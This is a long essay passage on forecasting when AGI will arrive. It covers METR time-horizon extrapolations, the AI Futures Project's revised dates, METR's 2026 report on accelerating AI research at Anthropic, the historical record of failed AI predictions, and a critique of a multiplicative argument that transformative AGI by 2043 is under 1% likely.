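The last step accounts for AI speeding up AI research. A simple way to do this is to assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the 7.4 doublings take 38 months instead of 52, which moves the date from mid-2030 to spring 2029. The effect is greater for more distant targets. For example, the date for the hundred-year horizon moves from 2034 to 2030. A full model gives each of these quantities a range, runs the calculation thousands of times with different values, and counts how many runs reach the target by a given date.

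The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The margin of error on Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the slower rate. METR had too few very long tasks to measure it more precisely, and by May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works there, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By early March she thought that was much too low.

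Choosing *H* is harder, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. METR's horizon also reflects what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, not what someone who knows the project well could do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that the trend was of little use for predicting when AGI would arrive, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

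METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve, and it had seen no slowing that would justify a curve that levels off. But exponential trends do end, even when they fit past data well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's revenue, which was growing at an annualised 8,400%. If that growth continued, the revenue would equal world GDP in 2028, which nobody would take as a forecast.

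### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has the best-documented trend model. In its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI automates all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the model put superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his own estimate. Some news sites were still presenting those dates as new in October 2026, long after the group had revised them.

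In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, so a scenario that many readers had thought wild was running months late. That range doesn't account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

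From then on, the dates moved earlier. The table shows the main changes, but only rows about the same milestone are comparable.

| Forecast made | Whose | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2030 |
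| November 2026 | all authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The December model used METR's time horizons to calculate when this would happen. By the summer its developers were unhappy with that method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithms improved, and the answer could change the forecast date a great deal.

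They therefore added two other measures, company revenue and their preferred measure, coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. The uplift method subtracts one from the uplift and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra half doubles every six months, they will be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The extrapolation continues until uplift reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. This avoids having to define full automation in terms of hours of work, but it requires a good estimate of how much AI helps, and most such estimates come from asking the engineers.

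These changes made the August forecasts only slightly earlier. Three months later, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had dropped by about three years.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main cause was a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

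The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Public models alone would not have shown this so clearly. Mowshowitz points out, at thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that without the unreleased models one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.)

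METR then tried to explain the acceleration, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that this came mainly from AI helping researchers, not from AI doing research alone. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. Speeding up individuals also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

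Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next year, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

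Lifland and colleagues used the report to make a forecast, estimating that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This fits METR's numbers if the 80% is treated as an exponent, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching such a figure by November.

They then narrowed the thousands of possible futures in their model to those that matched the 1.7 speed-up. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027 in half of these. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments, and another extended the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs.

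If a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, filtering for runs that match it leaves only the model's few fastest runs, which predict very early dates. Those dates are the right inference if the model describes AI research well, but if it is wrong in some basic way, the remaining runs may match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons. A search for what had gone wrong reached no firm conclusion. Agreement among the simpler methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since several of them use Anthropic's own figures and most assume that a recent change will continue.

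The philosopher Toby Ord has also criticised METR's estimate. He noted that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he read the scores as showing progress 1.4 times as fast. If 80% of that came from AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3, the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. On Ord's reading, the public evidence gives little reason to bring forecasts forward. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's case that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but readers would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

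There are also doubts about the comparison. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, and METR thought that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to undermine the result, but ended up convinced by it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of their argument, because a company can also spend more on experiments and people.

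Many forecasters nevertheless moved to earlier dates. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, was more cautious about the automated researcher, giving it somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thought that people making large revisions were mostly catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. Wiblin had already described a broad move towards earlier dates in July, well before the report. However, so many people revised their forecasts after reading the same report that their agreement in November adds little to the evidence in it.

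### Whether real work follows the benchmarks

METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, which the technologist Ramez Naam argues give a badly misleading picture. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their agents perform inside the companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. At the same success rate, estimates from benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

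A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would lag by only 20 months with a doubling time of four months, or 35 months with a doubling time of seven. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly makes up such gaps, so his case depends more on a second finding. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete grew far more slowly than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap was widening.

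By the earlier formula, going from a horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 12.9 doublings. That would happen in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, in spring 2034 if it takes seven months, and in 2039 if it takes a year. On these assumptions, AGI arrives by the end of 2035 only if the horizon for real work doubles at least once every eight and a half months or so. Nobody has a long enough record of real work to say whether it does, and four months of data from one company is a very short record.

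Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors are new to each project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code can often do the work up to ten times as fast. An "eight-hour" benchmark task might therefore take an insider less than an hour. If this difference in speed accounts for a full factor of ten, a gap of about 3.3 times, or less than two doublings, remains unexplained at OpenAI.

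The horizon also depends on the success rate required. If success at real work falls with task length along the simplified curve above, with *b* equal to 1, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. An 80% standard makes sense for work that nobody will check, but a researcher who can easily discard failed attempts may benefit a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. This is one way Naam and METR could both be right. Agents that can handle only short tasks by themselves may still speed up the people who use them, and Anthropic's staff described this happening. Naam and METR also studied different companies, and Anthropic has not released figures like OpenAI's, an omission Naam calls irresponsible.

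Rodriguez agrees that the biggest caveat to METR's estimate is its reliance on work that is easy to grade, but argues that benchmarks can also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update to its time-horizon work, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on models of a year earlier, which were clearly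 below it.

Designing a good test requires the kind of judgement an automated researcher would need, so these results are more directly relevant to a 2027 date than another doubling on coding tasks would be. They are also harder to extrapolate, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are two points on a scale with no units. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

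## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

The usual list of failed AGI forecasts includes some quotations that are misleading out of context and one that may be invented. Skeptics use these failures to argue from a base rate, meaning how often similar predictions have come true in the past. They say that people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and have always been wrong, so a forecast for 2035 will probably fail too, however well its curve fits the data.

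### The first generation

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and a journal printed it early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found beautiful. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

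None of the four was a forecast of AGI. The table lists the chess prediction alongside bolder ones from the same period and predictions by two later forecasters. Most of the early entries come from Muehlhauser (2016), who consulted the original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

| Made | Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | computer chess champion | by 1967 | 30 years late |
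| 1959 | Good | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | wrong |
| 1960 | Simon | machines able to do any work a man can do | by 1980 | wrong |
| 1962 | Good | explosive progress driven by machines | 1978 | wrong |
| 1965 | Good | ultraintelligent machine | probably by 2000 | did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | within a generation | wrong |
| 1970 | Good | ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | wrong |
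| 1993 | Vinge | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | computer that passes the Turing test | by 2029 | open |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | the singularity | 2045 | open |

People usually date Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because Simon predicted in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That defence is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and people can have one even if machines are better at everything. Simon's prediction about what machines would be able to do was wrong on either reading.

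The British mathematician I. J. Good changed his forecast for AI several times. In 1959 he guessed it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. His best-known forecast, from 1965, was that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was "more probable than not" before the century ended. That could mean a chance of only 55%, so this forecast counts less against him than the others do.

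Marvin Minsky of MIT, who died in 2016, wrote in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime, a claim too weak to be proved wrong. In 1967 he made a definite forecast that a generation would be enough, and he was wrong. His most quoted forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, where he supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. The article had other errors. The reporter, Brad Darrach, gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that a robot could explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, but the article is poor evidence that he made the forecast.

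The field also included less optimistic researchers. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, and 42% of them correctly expected adult-level machine intelligence to take more than fifty years. Another 27% expected it within twenty years and 32% in twenty to fifty years, and both groups were wrong. The median answer was about fifty years, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes was further off than the median in most surveys since 2005.

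After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI arriving within the next few decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. The saying that AI has always been twenty years away fits the 1960s fairly well, but hardly anyone published such a forecast in the two decades that followed.

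### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Two of those three forecasts came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge (1993) reports in *Technological Singularity* that Moravec expected this in ten to forty years, or between 2003 and 2033. Matching the brain's computing power is an easier target than AGI, because AGI also requires software, which Vinge expected to take longer.

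Vinge's own forecast appears in the same article, which he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years". In brackets, he noted the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, Vinge added: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." People sometimes count him among the failures because the thirty years ended in March 2023, although the range he gave runs to 2030.

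Vinge's central expectation was therefore too early, but his outer limits have not yet been proved wrong, since the window has four years left. The event he forecast also differs slightly from AGI. It requires intelligence above the human level, and he allowed for routes other than AI, including computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the event would probably fall inside his window.

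The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He expects the singularity in 2045, meaning a profound transformation of human capability, with machine intelligence vastly exceeding all human intelligence. People often confuse the two dates. Only the first is close to a forecast of AGI, though a machine could pass a conversation test and still be unable to do many jobs. Kurzweil has kept both dates for about two decades, whereas Good changed his every few years.

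### Counting the predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of a large set of such forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

They tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate had named a date within five years of their expected death. The second is that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, which had some support. Of the forecasts they classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed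 as non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else.

That conclusion rested on a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. One column of the spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and the entry "expert authority" meant roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala read the column as a list of who was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

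When Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters by occupation, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. The clustering was weaker but still present, and it was strongest among the people most committed to AGI. Self-selection would produce this pattern, and probably does among today's executives.

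The database also included duplicates, whole surveys entered as one person's view, and statements that were not about general AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version without these entries, which has 65 predictions. About 70% of them come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people answering a survey, so collections of quotations will make a field seem to expect AI sooner than it does.

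The cleaned data do support one part of the base-rate argument, that the first generation of forecasters was unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away. Thirty years is the median for the whole set, so this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Some forecasts of particular AI abilities have been too early and others too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares an earlier survey of AI researchers with what happened. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but machines still could not do it when the article appeared. They expected AI to write simple programs, such as a standard sorting routine, in 2026, but it did so in 2021. In July 2021, a review of 64 settled Metaculus questions about AI found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters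 had expected faster progress than occurred, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Language models then improved much faster than most experts had expected, and forecasters began to underestimate progress instead.

Mathematics has the clearest record, because outsiders set the problems and grade the answers. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for many future events, including an AI winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that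 the organisers certified only DeepMind's result because OpenAI had not officially entered.

Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

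People who followed AI closely did only a little better. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, put it at over 16%. They agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit (log₂(16/8)) if an AI won gold, and Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84)) if none did. Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought the result unlikely. Christiano had said beforehand that neither of them had studied the question carefully, and that others could reasonably decide not to change their minds much because of the bet.

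According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, predicted as a doctoral student in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by July 2025. He thought everyone else was too optimistic.

A year later the contest was too easy to measure the best systems. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores on the 2026 problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that an investor who tried the problems on four other leading models got 42 out of 42 from each.

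In a July 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that Olympiad problems take students about an hour and a half each, whereas research takes months or years. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it. Litt had given no date and had allowed that the obstacles might fall soon, so he made no false forecast, but his remark shows how the prospect looked to a careful expert sixteen months before the proof.

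The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were further off. AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human input. Grace and colleagues report that the pooled answer was even later than the 2047 date for machines that could do every task. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, does not strictly meet the condition because he guided the early work. However, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI working alone has solved five of the 49 open research problems in a collection called FrontierMath, and that people working with AI have solved another five.

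### What the failures imply for 2035

Every forecast of AGI whose date has passed was wrong. That would be true even if AGI were going to arrive next month, because any forecast that comes due before the event has to fail. In 1996, every expired forecast of a computer chess champion had also been wrong. The 15 failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's database all failed because AGI had not arrived by 2012, so they are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. Many other forecasts in the database have not come due, since their median date is 2030.

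A fairer base rate counts years instead of forecasts. Suppose someone knows only that AGI has failed to arrive for *m* years, and began by thinking that the yearly chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. A standard result, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives the chance that it also fails to arrive in the next *n* years:

chance of no AGI = (*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so *m*, the number of years without AGI, is 70, and nine years remain until the end of 2035. The chance of no AGI by then is 71/80, so the chance of AGI is about 11%. If the count starts after 2012, when the neural-network methods behind today's systems came into wide use, *m* is 14 and the chance of AGI is about 38%. There are arguments for either starting point. Even the lower figure is well above zero, and the calculation leaves out what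 is known about how AI works and how fast it is improving.

Early forecasters went wrong partly by underestimating the computing power needed and extrapolating from very few successes. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung phone from 2015 was 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Simon admitted in his lecture that there were very few successful programs of the kind he was extrapolating from. Today's forecasters have far more powerful computers and systems that already do skilled work, so they are unlikely to repeat those mistakes, but they could be making new ones. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they predict badly. A forecast that extends a trend to AGI is reliable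 only if grind is enough, and Hassabis thought in 2025 that half of the remaining progress would have to come from new ideas.

AI's unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics is weaker evidence for early AGI than it may seem. Some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue later won at chess without being able to do anything else. Today's systems are much more general than Deep Blue, but forecasters could still be too pessimistic about mathematics, where computers can check proofs, and too optimistic about AGI, which also requires the abilities that AI is slowest to acquire.

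A good short-term record does not show whose forecasts for 2035 to believe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the early questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Long-range forecasts are even harder to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead and found that most were too vague to score.

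Some unusually clear tests of these forecasts are coming soon. Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test is 2029, and the period Vinge gave for his prediction runs to the end of 2030. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

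## The case that AGI within a decade is improbable

A sceptic who puts AGI by 2035 at 1% or 2% needs an argument about what it takes to build AGI, because the failures of past forecasters do not by themselves justify a figure that low. One such argument is that many separate things have to go right, and it is very unlikely that all of them will in time. Another is that today's systems lack something essential that more computing power won't supply.

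### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the first argument in the most detail and arrives at 0.4%. The paper was entered in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges had given probabilities from about 10% to about 45%. Neither author was hostile to AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. Sanders also had a doctorate in applied physics and had done well in several forecasting competitions. Their deadline falls seven years after the end of 2035, so the same reasoning must give a lower figure for 2035.

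The contest asked about transformative AGI, which the paper interprets as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. The price includes computing, a share of the training cost and, where a job needs one, a robot body. The price limit is lenient, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that, but the rest of the definition is strict.

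Their method is to list events that must all happen and multiply the probabilities, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

chance of all = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
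| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

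"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" gives only a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms will be invented by 2043, because much easier problems had held researchers up for decades. One project had spent ten years trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, whose connections are all known, and the simulated worm still could not crawl or eat. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

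The second step concerns practice. People learn most jobs by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. Each attempt depends on the one before, so faster chips do not help much. In the paper's example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can. If an AI needed the twenty or thirty years a person takes to become a working chemist, an algorithm invented in the 2030s would miss the deadline. To avoid that, developers would need realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies that pool their experience.

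The third step, getting the cost down to $25 an hour, has the lowest probability. The authors estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed perhaps 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and cost about $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain with H100s would therefore cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better hardware to supply a factor of 10 to 100. The rest had to come from AGI needing less computation than a brain. They were so unsure how much it would need that they gave equal weight to ten possibilities, ranging from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. Combining the hardware and computation estimates gave a probability of 16%.

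The next two steps are manufacturing enough robots and enough chips. If AGI did a tenth of the world's work, most of it physical, and a robot lasted 20,000 hours, manufacturers would have to build about 40 million robots a year. The chips might require anywhere from 300,000 to 1 billion silicon wafers, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

The last five steps cover events that could delay transformative AGI past 2043. Governments might step in as people saw their jobs at risk. An expensive superintelligence might advise people to slow down. China might invade Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's AI chips, or a country that expected AGI to destroy its economy and military standing might start a war. The estimate for depressions is based on a 10% chance of one in twenty years and the assumption that half of them would cause enough delay to matter.

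The first five steps multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%, so the total would still be about 1% even if peace, health and prosperity were guaranteed. The number of steps also matters a great deal. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, although anyone who looked at them one at a time would expect every one to succeed. For an overall chance of 50%, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

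The paper acknowledges that a method like this is almost certain to produce a low number. In defence of the method, it gives an estimate of 41% for 2100, because by then there would be time for slow training, new factories and recovery from a war. This shows that the method can produce a substantial probability, but not that the probabilities for 2043 are right.

### The critics and the authors' replies

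Readers criticised the paper at length online, and Sanders answered many of them. A common objection was that the probabilities shouldn't be multiplied because the steps are correlated, with progress in one tending to bring progress in others. This is mathematically wrong, because the product is exact however closely the steps are linked, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance and always happen together. Given the first, the second has a 100% chance, so the product is 50%, not 25%. Sanders replied that the paper's estimates allowed for such links, and that the 46% estimate for chip production would have been much lower without the assumption that AGI was on its way.

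A forecaster can go wrong by not raising the later probabilities enough. The paper gives a well-known example from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver imagined six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and got a 2% chance of his winning it. But a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than people thought at the beginning, and should be given more than a 50% chance at the sixth.

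Critics found several places where the paper may have done the same. It based the chance of a depression on history, but if AI were about to do nearly all work cheaply, the economy would probably be growing fast. Its estimate of the risk from a war over Taiwan assumed that chip production would stay concentrated there, but the fifth step requires a vast expansion of production, some of it presumably elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the paper's figure might be too pessimistic. One critic also thought the timing was inconsistent. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the cases where they do happen, they will usually be completed shortly before that date, which leaves little time for a war to interfere. Sanders answered that the disruptions would come while the steps were still under way, and that expensive AGI would exist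 for quite some time before the transformative kind.

The list also has five events that could delay AGI and none that could speed it up. The same critic suggested three that could: a race between nations, breakthroughs made by an expensive superintelligence, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of making AGI arrive in time when it would otherwise be late, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to around 14%. With 1% for each, the total is about 3%. Sanders agreed that it was very reasonable to include such events. The 5% figures are guesses, and the critic admitted that one such event may not be enough if AGI would otherwise be decades late. But when an estimate is as small as 0.4%, a few omitted events can easily outweigh it, even if they are unlikely.

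Another critic doubted that the steps were separate requirements, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips AGI needs, and a cleverer AGI can manage with clumsier robots. Similarly, if five relay runners each have an even chance of beating their own average time, all five will do so in only one race in 32, but the team will beat its average total in about half of its races. This criticism is partly unfair, because the third step already combines software and hardware in one calculation, and the fifth covers a wide range of needs. It applies better to the first, second and fourth steps, each of which requires a fixed achievement whatever happens in the other steps.

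Some critics thought the contest used the wrong definition. They were mainly worried about AI that could endanger humanity, which might not be cheap or able to do physical work such as fixing a sink. Leaving out the steps for cheap inference (running a trained model) and robots raises the overall probability to 4%, and also leaving out chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders replied that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI, and that he would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition.

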